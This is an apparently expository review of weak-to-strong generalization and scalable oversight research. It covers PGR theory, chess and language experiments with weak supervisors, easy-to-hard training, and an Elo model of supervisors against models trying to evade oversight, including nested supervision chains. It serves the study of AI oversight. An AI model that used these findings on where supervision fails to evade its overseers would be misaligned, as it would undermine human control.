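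Under these assumptions, a student trained on correct answers (the strong ceiling) would make no errors. The performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from squared errors, is then at least the misfit divided by the supervisor's error. In the example, it is 4/5, or 0.8.

On artificial data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly matched the misfit. They also tested molecular datasets, including one on how readily compounds dissolve in fats. There, the student was a standard-size language model for molecules, and the eight supervisors were much smaller models of varying width. The formula predicts that the student's error will be at most 0.90 with the widest supervisor and 1.20 with the narrowest. The measured errors were 1.07 and 1.24, and the student's error exceeded the predicted limit with all eight supervisors. This can happen because the student could not represent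 the correct answers exactly and the number of labels was finite. A second theorem in the paper adds error terms for both. The formula was still useful for choosing between students, since the one with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest measured error.

A student's disagreement with its supervisor is a good sign only if the student can represent the right answers. Suppose the two puzzles take 10 and 12 steps, and the student cannot tell them apart. A supervisor that predicts 10.5 and 11.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, but the student trained on its labels answers 11 to both and has an error of 1. Charikar and colleagues saw the same effect when they swapped the two roles in their artificial tests, and the misfit between student and supervisor then matched the student's loss of accuracy.

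They also found that the larger network is not always the stronger one. In the original tests, both networks learned their features from ten practice tasks with 2,000 examples each. With only five tasks of 250 examples each, the smaller network learned better features, and the larger one did worse than its supervisor.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss usually used to train language models. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) drop the convexity assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They find that a gain is more likely when the student comes close to an averaged version of its supervisor, and that with squared error, making the student larger can ensure this. But the misfit still has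 to be measured from a training run, so these formulas cannot predict the gain at a capability gap nobody has tried.

### Correcting errors from neighbouring examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan explain the gain differently, for classification tasks. Their explanation depends on neighbours, which are examples that should get the same answer, such as two paraphrases of a sentence. A student that treats neighbours alike cannot copy a wrong label without also misclassifying correctly labelled neighbours, which raises its training loss. If there are enough of these neighbours, the student fits the labels best by ignoring the wrong one.

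They turn this into a limit on the student's error within each class. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, it is

student's error ≤ *d* + *a*(1 − 1.5*c*)

Here *a* is the supervisor's error rate, *d* is the share of weak labels that the student does not reproduce, and *c* measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If *c* is 0.9, any large enough share *p* of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours that include at least a share 0.9*p* of the wrongly labelled ones.

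Suppose the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time and the student gives a different answer from the supervisor's label 25% of the time. With *c* at 0.9, the student's error is at most 14.5%, about half the supervisor's. With *c* at 0.4 and the same supervisor accuracy, the limit rises to 37%, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

An experiment tested the idea on film reviews, with a crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appears more often. If the two words appear equally often, it gives no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences.

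| True class of review | Estimated *c* | Rule's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, but it made no net improvement on positive ones, where the connection was weaker and the labels were worse. It also generalized to reviews the rule had left unlabelled, getting 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong. Two classes are too few to show that *c* caused the difference. The pretrained representation matters too, because a student that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

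In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, renaming the islanders or reordering their statements produces a neighbour. If the supervisor's mistakes depend on wording, a puzzle it gets wrong will often have neighbours it gets right, and the student can use these to correct the label. If the supervisor fails on every "if and only if" statement, it also mislabels all the renamed versions, so the student can't use them to correct the label.

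The theory requires the supervisor to be wrong on fewer than half of the examples in each class, so it doesn't cover very weak supervisors. For supervisors that meet this requirement, the formula doesn't tie *c* to the capability gap. Part of the guarantee in a related analysis of misleading patterns, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), holds when the examples the supervisor trained on and the examples it labels contain the same mix of groups. An experimenter who trains a supervisor on one mix of puzzles and has it label another could lose that part of the guarantee.

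### How the gain changes with the gap

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show why accuracy alone cannot predict the gain. They study students whose answers depend linearly on the labels. This includes models that train only a final linear layer, but not full fine-tuning. For the simplest of these students, the supervisor's error splits exactly into a part the student inherits in full and a part it filters out. In the first two-puzzle example, the supervisor's errors are +3 and −1. The student inherits an error of +1 on each puzzle, and the remaining +2 and −2 cancel.

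The same total error can consist almost entirely of either of its two parts. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In another pair of their cases, the problems and weak labels are identical, but training on one supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 3 in the second. An experimenter needs correct labels to determine which case applies, because no amount of unlabelled data is enough. A puzzle's answer key supplies those labels.

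Any curve of gain against gap depends on an assumption about how the supervisor's errors change as it gets weaker. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, assume that the supervisor errs only because it is small. Both models are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and is trained as well as possible on correct answers, while the student is infinitely wide. If error is scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's.

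In this setting, an infinitely wide student trained on correct answers could reach zero error, so the capability gap, measured in squared error, equals the supervisor's error. The largest gain and the highest PGR can then be calculated.

| Supervisor's error (the gap) | Lowest possible student error | Largest possible gain | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
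| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The largest possible gain rises until the gap is 0.5 and then falls, but the highest possible PGR falls all the way.

These figures are limits, and a student may do much worse. Oliveira and Paquette show that the student can get within a constant factor of the limit when the target function has a single level of complexity and the random features behave like Gaussian ones. When the target mixes simple and complex parts, the student can fall short because each part needs a different amount of training.

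The student learns what the supervisor gets right before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, so training has to stop at the right time. If training continues indefinitely, the student in this model ends up with exactly the supervisor's error, however large the gap between them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in small image-style networks. When data were plentiful, the student corrected labels early in training but could get worse if training went on too long. An experimenter who trains every student for the same number of steps may therefore be measuring the effect of a poor stopping time as well as the effect of the capability gap.

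The effect of extra labels is less clear. They help in the car example, where the supervisor's errors look like noise to the student. But *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that an intermediate number of labels works best in its model, where the student can beat its supervisor even though both have the same capacity and training rule. It cites language-model experiments from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) in which adding more labels eventually removed the gain, even across a large gap in capacity. *Distillation Scaling Laws* also reports that students larger than their teacher outperformed it when the compute budget was big enough. Both results could be true if the gain appears only after a good deal of training and then fades.

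How much a student can improve on a weaker supervisor also depends on the kind of error the supervisor makes. Some of that error is variance, which would change if the supervisor had trained on a different sample of data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when variance dominates, a suitably chosen student can always improve on its supervisor's scaling law, so the student's error falls faster than the supervisor's as training resources grow. In contrast, a supervisor too small to represent part of a task will miss that part whatever sample it trains on, so the student must learn it from another source.

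In one model from *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), the student learns the easy features of a task from the weak labels and relies on its broader pretraining for the hard ones. Better pretraining would then widen the gap between student and supervisor and also increase the student's gain. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that PGR rose with student size on standard language tasks, but not their finding that it fell with student size on chess puzzles.

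### A rating for each side

The contest that Engels and colleagues study involves no training. A model's two Elo ratings, one for supervising and one for evading supervision, both depend on its general ability, *g*. In a particular game, each rating is

- *E*<sub>1</sub> if *g* is at or below a lower threshold *g*<sub>1</sub>
- *E*<sub>1</sub> + *α*(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>) if *g* is between the thresholds
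- *E*<sub>2</sub> if *g* is at or above an upper threshold *g*<sub>2</sub>

The slope *α* is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. With a slope of 0.5, for example, gaining 400 points of general ability adds 200 points in the game, which raises an even chance of winning to 76%. Above the upper threshold, further gains in general ability add no points in the game.

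The counting-to-21 game, where each move adds one to four, has a perfect strategy, so skill at it levels off. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number on that list, and finally 21, by adding five minus the opponent's move. Many games do not show all three parts of the curve, so Engels and colleagues also fit simpler versions and choose between them with a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

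The fit to this game is modest evidence for the formula. Any game with a simple perfect strategy will tend to produce some flat stretches when the models differ widely in ability, and 14 models are few for fitting a curve with four parameters.

### Chains of supervisors

If a supervisor is too weak for the target student, it could oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap at each one but also gives the chain more places to fail.

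When both slopes are 1, the chance that a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds is

*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10<sup>(*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400</sup>]<sup>−*n*</sup>

*G* is the gap in general ability between the first supervisor and the target student, and *D* is the student's lead in the game itself. The table gives results for *G* = 400.

| Student's lead in the game | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
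| −400 | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| 0 | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 400 | 9% | 6% | 3% |

Suppose the supervisor and student start level in the game, even though the student is 400 points ahead in general ability. The game then favours supervisors by 400 points when general ability is equal. With an intermediate model halfway between the two in general ability, the supervisor at each step leads by 200 points in the game and has a 76% chance of winning. The chance of winning both steps is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%, which is better than the 50% chance from a single step.

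Now suppose the student starts with a lead of 400 in the game, which then gives neither side an advantage at equal general ability. The supervisor's chance of winning in a single step is 9%. With two steps, the student leads by 200 at each one, so the supervisor has a 24% chance at each step but must win both, and 0.24 × 0.24 is only about 6%. Using more, smaller steps doesn't help, because the chance at each step never gets above 50%. Splitting an oversight task in two is worthwhile only if the chance at each step is higher than the square root of the single-step chance. Here the square root is 30%, and the chance at each step is only 24%. In the level game, the square root is 71% and the chance at each step is 76%, so splitting helps.

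Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the lead in the game equals the general gap. Algebra also gives a short proof. Let *a* = 10<sup>*G*/(400*n*)</sup>. The chance of success is 1/(1 + *a*)<sup>*n*</sup> for a chain of *n* steps and 1/(1 + *a*<sup>*n*</sup>) for a single step. Expanding (1 + *a*)<sup>*n*</sup> gives 1 + *a*<sup>*n*</sup> plus other positive terms, so the chain always has a larger denominator and therefore a smaller chance of success.

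For real games, "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fitted the slopes and starting levels from matches between language models and calculated the best number of steps. At a general gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, where a judge decides which of two opposing models is right. It was 13.5% in Mafia, where five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting, and lower still in the other games. The Debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

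In both Debate and Mafia, skill at supervising rose faster with general ability than skill at evading did, so longer chains of supervision became more useful as the gap grew. Even with longer chains, the overall chance of success generally fell as the gap grew, towards about 50% in Debate.

All these rates are extrapolations. The 14 models had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they tried to defeat their supervisors only because a prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues measured only single contests, and for whole chains they multiplied the chances as if the steps were independent. If a weakness in the first supervisor carries over to the models it approves, later steps will be more likely to fail than the formula implies. Burns and colleagues' chess experiments with intermediate models tested a different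 kind of chain, in which each model trains on labels from the one before.

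## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's answers

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested weak labels on chess puzzles, standard language tasks, and predictions of which chatbot reply people would prefer. They used base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, with pretraining only. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was often above 0.5 for the largest students on language tasks, but only about 0.1 on chatbot replies. In chess it ranged from near zero to above 0.4, depending on which weak and strong models were paired.

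### The chess experiment

Burns and colleagues drew their chess puzzles at random from a Lichess collection. They fine-tuned each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, had it label another 50,000, and trained the student on those labels. They kept 5,000 more for testing. The prompt for each puzzle listed the moves that led to the position, and the model had to continue the list with the best next move. Only that move counted as correct. In one easy puzzle, White has just moved a rook to c1, and the answer is for Black's queen to capture it with check.

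Each weak label was the single move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability. If a supervisor gave a 35% probability to a wrong move and 33% to the right one, the student trained only on the wrong one. Training made five passes through the labels, without early stopping.

With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and making the student larger barely improved its accuracy. Larger supervisors gave better results, and PGR passed 0.4 for some small gaps between supervisor and student. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

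PGR can fall even when larger students become more accurate, because the strong ceiling also rises with size. In an image experiment in the same paper, AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled photographs for two students. The weaker student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. In chess, however, accuracy levelled off as students grew and may even have started to fall.

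### The student before training

The pretraining data for these models included chess games, all from players rated 1800 or higher, so a large student could solve some puzzles before it was trained on any labels. Burns and colleagues measured this zero-shot baseline and found that some students did worse than it after training on labels from much weaker supervisors.

PGR can't show whether training made the student worse, because the formula leaves out the student's score before training. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the untrained student 45%, and the trained student 35%, and the ceiling is 60%. The PGR is 15/40, or about 0.38, which looks like a moderate success even though training lowered the student's score by 10 percentage points. An experiment with weak labels therefore needs the untrained student's score as well as the three used to calculate PGR.

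The baseline matters less when the student has not yet learned what the task is. On seven of the language tasks, most models did poorly when given only a short instruction. The largest models did far better, and on many tasks, five correctly answered examples in the prompt brought them close to fine-tuned performance.

### Language tasks and reward modelling

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 datasets into yes-or-no questions on subjects from ethics to film reviews. Even very weak supervisors gave a PGR above 0.2. PGR rose with larger supervisors, as in chess. It also rose with larger students, whereas in chess it fell.

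The third task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on such predictions, so this task is the closest of the three to real supervision. It also had the worst results, with a PGR that was usually about 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2, even when the gap between the weak and strong models was small.

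The chess and language experiments differed in more than their subject, so the results don't establish that chess is harder for weak labels than language. Larger students agreed less often with their supervisors on all three tasks. Disagreeing with a wrong label on a yes-or-no question always gives the right answer, but in chess the student can choose another wrong move. Students on the language tasks were also trained on their supervisors' probabilities, which indicated the supervisors' confidence in each label. For these tasks, the researchers stopped training when the student's agreement with a separate set of weak labels was highest, which they did not do in chess.

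When to stop training matters most when the gap between student and supervisor is large. In reward modelling, a student with a much weaker supervisor often improved at first, then got worse before finishing its first pass through the data. Using correct labels to choose the best stopping point raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 in reward modelling and about 0.15 on language tasks, compared with training to the end. These gains give an idea of how much accuracy the students lost by copying the supervisor's mistakes, but the method isn't usable in practice because someone with correct labels wouldn't need the supervisor.

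Burns and colleagues also tried to directly discourage copying by adding a confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's own confident answers even where they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, it helped little or did harm. The method also requires a rough estimate of how common each answer should be, which is practical for yes-or-no questions but not for chess moves. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training.

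### Going through intermediate models

PGR in chess was high across small gaps and low across large ones, so it made sense to split a large gap into smaller steps. Burns and colleagues placed two models of intermediate size between supervisor and student. The supervisor labelled puzzles for the first intermediate model, which labelled puzzles for the second, which labelled puzzles for the student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. PGR improved, most of all for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off.

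Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and the three larger models have ceilings of 35%, 50% and 65%. If each model is trained on the previous one's answers with a PGR of 0.4, the three would reach 26%, 36% and 47%. If the largest model were trained directly on the supervisor's answers with a PGR of 0.1, it would reach only 24.5%. With a PGR of 0.6, however, direct training would also bring it to 47%, making the two intermediate models unnecessary.

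On language tasks and in reward modelling, PGR held steady or rose as the gap widened, so there was little to gain from smaller steps. In early tests, intermediate models brought small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports similar results with newer models on text unlike the training text. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, accuracy was 68.59% with bootstrapping (training through intermediate models) and 68.60% with plain training. With a pair of Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 67.79% and 67.69%. However, the gaps in that study were only about 4 points, so it provides little evidence about the large gaps where bootstrapping helped in chess.

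### Equal accuracy, different errors

The capability gap alone can't explain these results, because a student's performance also depends on the pattern of errors in its labels. Burns and colleagues showed this first with simple classifiers on SciQ, a set of science questions. They gave the student a list of numerical features that a language model computes for each question, and gave the supervisor only some of those features. The student could then reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

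The most informative case combines random and predictable errors. Some of one supervisor's labels were reversed at random, which made the labels less accurate overall. The student trained on them recovered to about the accuracy of the original supervisor but no higher, because it averaged away the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

They repeated the comparison with fine-tuned language models, again holding the accuracy of the labels fixed. Depending on the version, they put the wrong labels on random questions, on the longest or shortest questions, or on those where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied greatly between versions. Students quickly learned to make errors on long questions, because length is easy to detect. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With labels from a real supervisor, they tended to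 improve for a while and then begin to learn its mistakes.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave away the supervisor's label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108. The added sentence didn't change what the student knew about the task. A student that could predict its supervisor's answers from long experience, without being told them, could copy them in a similar way.

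### Learning from worked solutions

A weak label in these experiments is a single move or a yes-or-no answer. For a long calculation, the supervisor can instead write out its working, and the student learns to imitate every line. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* tested this in 2024 with Llama2-70b as the student and three smaller models as supervisors. The problems came from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

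Plain training on the supervisor's solutions did badly. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, the student scored 10.0% on MATH and the supervisor scored 11.6%. The test had 500 problems, so the difference is eight problems and could be chance. The GSM8K results are stronger evidence. Gemma-2b scored 25% there, and the student trained on its 7,000 solutions scored 29%, far below the ceiling of about 72%.

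Before fine-tuning, the same student reached 56% with four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt, none of which was guaranteed to be right. Fine-tuning on thousands of solutions reduced its accuracy to about half that. Training would have seemed to help if the baseline had been the student's accuracy without examples, which was only 18% even when it was told to think step by step. For problems that need written working, a prompt with a few examples is the fairer baseline.

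*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* then tried a filter. The student solved each problem after seeing four of the supervisor's solutions, and the researchers kept the problem only if both models gave the same final answer. Two models seldom arrive at the same wrong number by accident, so agreement suggests that the answer is correct. With Gemma-2b, 88% of the answers that passed the filter on GSM8K were correct. The student could then train on either model's solutions to the remaining problems. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K after one round of each kind of training.

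| Supervisor (own score) | All supervisor solutions | Agreed supervisor solutions | All student solutions | Agreed student solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b (25%) | 29% | 43% | 59% | 59% |
| Llama2-7b (34%) | 42% | 54% | 59% | 62% |
| Mistral-7b (60%) | 61% | 66% | 62% | 65% |

With Gemma-2b, the weakest supervisor, the student did about as well when trained on all its own solutions as when trained on only the filtered ones. Gemma-2b's four examples had shown the student what to do, and its answers to the other problems added almost nothing. Filtering by Mistral-7b's answers helped more, adding 3 to 5 points. The filter worked less well on harder problems. On MATH, only 448 of 6,000 problems passed the filter with Gemma-2b, and with Llama2-7b, fewer than half of the answers that the student and supervisor agreed on were correct.

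A second stage of training made use of the supervisor's mistakes. The filtered student solved each problem ten times, and if at least six attempts agreed, the researchers treated that answer as correct. They then trained the student to prefer a solution with that answer over one without it, using the supervisor's solution as one of the two. With Gemma-2b, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56% to as much as 65%. In a comparison with Llama2-7b, accuracy did not improve when both solutions came from the student. On MATH, one common training method lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points and another raised it by 1 to 2.

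In a final test, Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a set of olympiad problems published after the student model was released. Of 313 test problems, the supervisor solved 37, the student with plain training solved 39, and the student after both stages solved 49. The result is encouraging, but a gain of ten or twelve problems is weak evidence.

### Reasoning models as supervisors

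*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* repeated the idea in 2025 with supervisors trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. Its results on MATH show that a ratio can be misleading when it is reported without the student's starting score.

| Student and supervisor | Supervisor | Student before | Student after | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
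| 7B, taught by 0.5B | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 80.2% | 0.41 |
| 7B, taught by 1.5B | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 0.58 |
| 14B, taught by 1.5B | 59.0% | 62.2% | 70.2% | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| 14B, taught by 7B | 77.8% | 62.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 0.79 |

(Sizes are in billions of parameters. The 7B student is a version specialised in mathematics.)

The half-billion-parameter supervisor made its student worse by 8 points, yet measured by the ratio, it still closed 41% of the gap. The student's accuracy also fell on two other mathematics tests, but rose from 14% to 27% on a third, MinervaMath. In the other three rows, the supervisor was nearly as good as the untrained student, or better, so those rows are weak evidence about supervisors much weaker than their students. They do show that a supervisor no better than the student can still improve it, presumably by teaching it to reason at length.

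The paper's best-known figure, a recovery of about 94%, applies when the student trains only on solutions with a correct final answer. Selecting those solutions requires an answer key. With this filter, training on solutions from even the half-billion-parameter supervisor raised the student's score from 60.2% to 69.2%. An oversight experiment that withholds the answer key during training could not use this filter.

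### Deciding when to ignore the supervisor

Lang and colleagues tried to use the supervisor only where the student needs it. They trained the student to estimate whether it could already answer a question correctly. This training used a separate set of school science questions with correct answers. The student then trained on its own answer when the estimate was high, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The student was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2023.

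| Task | Supervisor | Gap in points | PGR, plain training | PGR, selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | GPT-2 | 29 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ (reading) | GPT-2 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | GPT-2 | 23 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 10 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 11 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 11 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective training helped in all six cases. With plain training and GPT-2 as the supervisor, PGR was more than ten times as high on SciQ as on BoolQ, although the gaps were similar, at 29 and 25 points. The size of the gap was therefore a poor predictor of PGR in this comparison.

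The method would be harder to use on puzzles. It depends on the student accurately estimating which questions it can answer, and this ability carried over poorly from science questions to the word problems in GSM8K. Lang and colleagues measured how often the estimate ranked a question the student could answer above one it could not, where guessing gives 50%. The estimate scored 89% on SciQ but 48% on GSM8K, and training on GSM8K raised the GSM8K score only to 69%.

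### Other replications since 2025

The confidence loss did very well in 2023 but has not worked reliably since. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, plain training had a PGR of 0.11 with the Llama pair and 0.30 with the Qwen pair, and the confidence loss lowered these to 0.01 and 0.18. The paper's own method, which combines three supervisors, reached 0.75 and 0.86. It had more sources of labels, so the comparison with a single supervisor is not quite even. However, two other methods with three supervisors did worse than plain training on both pairs.

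Combining supervisors can help if they know different things, and the same is true of a supervisor and its student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor at 70% and finish at 75%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the questions, so the student could improve on the supervisor's accuracy by combining what they both know. It would have no room to do so if it knew only things the supervisor also knew. The study tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks from 2023 and measured how similar the models in each pair were before training.

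*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) presents a method meant to improve the weak supervisor's text. The method compares a small model before and after alignment training, and favours wording that the training made more likely. The aim is to keep what the model learned from that training and remove some of its general weaknesses.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on a set of chat data, using about 800 hours of combined research time and $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the results vanished in production, so the 0.97 is best read as a score for one pair of small models on one dataset.

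### Few experiments on generated puzzles

Almost all of this work uses fixed collections of questions. Few experiments train a student on weak labels for procedurally generated puzzles, and the chess results from 2023 are still the main evidence from any kind of puzzle. Among newer studies, *SwS* (2025) comes closest. It generates mathematics problems in areas where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student is weak, and uses a generally weaker model's answers as the reference for training. It discards problems on which the student consistently disagrees with those answers, and training on the rest improved the student. But a language model writes the problems, and they have no guaranteed answer, so the experimenters could not set the supervisor's error rate or measure it exactly.

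Researchers could use a puzzle generator to find out why larger students did worse in chess. For the same Knights and Knaves puzzle, they can ask a yes-or-no question about one islander or ask for the types of all ten. They could train students of several sizes on both versions, keeping the supervisor's accuracy equal and either including or leaving out its probabilities. If PGR fell as students got larger only when they had to name all ten types, the chess result would likely be due to the form of the answer rather than to chess itself. If PGR fell in both versions, the more likely cause would be the reasoning that puzzles require.

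## Training only on problems the supervisor can solve

One option is for the supervisor to label only the problems it can solve correctly. The student then has to solve harder problems without having trained on any. For example, a supervisor that can reliably do seven steps of arithmetic but not forty could supply correct answers for chains of up to seven steps, and the experimenter would test the student on chains of forty. Researchers call success at this easy-to-hard generalization.

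A student trained on wrong labels can fit them best by learning its supervisor's mistakes. Training only on problems the supervisor can solve removes those mistakes, but it doesn't show the student how to solve harder problems, and a method that works on small problems may fail on large ones. For example, a student can solve three-person Knights and Knaves puzzles by trying all eight possible answers, but a fifteen-person puzzle has 32,768. Burns and colleagues describe this setup as covariate shift, meaning that the questions change between training and testing but the right answer to any given question does not. They consider it unclear whether this design or their main one, which uses unreliable labels, is more relevant to supervising superhuman models.

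In practice, the supervisor also has to know which problems it can solve. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, the top 5% to 20% in each class. This helped when the labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. They saw the same pattern in language tasks and in chess.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021), an early study of easy-to-hard generalization, used recurrent networks. These apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can run for more rounds on larger mazes or longer sums than they did in training. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) cites this work as evidence that extra computation at test time helps with problems that need more steps than the training problems did. A reasoning model can similarly use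 more computation by writing out longer working.

### Easy chess puzzles and hard ones

For chess, Burns and colleagues set the cutoff by Lichess rating. They trained models with correct answers on puzzles rated at most 800, 900, and so on up to 1300, then tested them on puzzles of all ratings and separately on a hard set rated above 2000. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one with the lowest cutoff, which had 25,000 because no more were available. Lichess rates players on the same scale as puzzles, and a player rated 1300 would be expected to solve a puzzle rated 2000 less than 2% of the time.

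Even models trained only on the easiest puzzles did better than the zero-shot baseline on the full test set. The improvement often extended well past the cutoff, to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard set, though, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

One possible explanation is that easy puzzles can often be solved with an obvious capture or check, so training on thousands of them teaches the model to prefer such moves. Before that, the model had learned from the games of players rated 1800 or higher, whose moves may be a better guide to hard positions. A researcher could test this by counting how often the model chooses captures and checks on hard puzzles before and after training on the easy ones.

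Burns and colleagues also varied the cutoff on language tasks, where they defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They kept the number of training examples fixed and used only correct labels. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as they allowed harder examples into training, but for small students it eventually fell when the examples became too hard for them to fit. Large students often did well with easy examples alone. Limiting the difficulty of the training examples can therefore lower a student's accuracy even when every label is correct.

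### How much easy questions teach language models

Hase and colleagues scored their students only on hard questions, using a ratio called supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

Each term in the SGR is the same model's accuracy on the hard questions. Suppose an untrained student solves 30% of ten-person puzzles, training on ten-person puzzles raises this to 50%, and training on four-person puzzles raises it to 45%. The SGR is 15/20, or 0.75. If training on four-person puzzles instead lowered the score to 25%, the SGR would be −0.25. A negative SGR here means that training on the easier puzzles lowered the student's accuracy, which performance gap recovered (PGR) can miss.

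The main student was Llama-2-70b, a base model without instruction training. It was either given eight or ten examples in its prompt or trained on 160. The questions covered school science, college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and school word problems. Easy word problems, for example, took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, and stayed near 100% on the science and mathematics questions for Llama-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

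The recovered share of the gap fell as the distance in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and they do not claim that ten examples teach it new skills. They also could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining. A puzzle generator would remove this doubt, because an experimenter can create the test problems after pretraining.

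Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that such results overestimate easy-to-hard generalization. They rated questions by how thousands of language models had answered them, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and fits them to the formula

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

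This is the Elo formula in different units, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 units here. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group, and tested it on the other nine.

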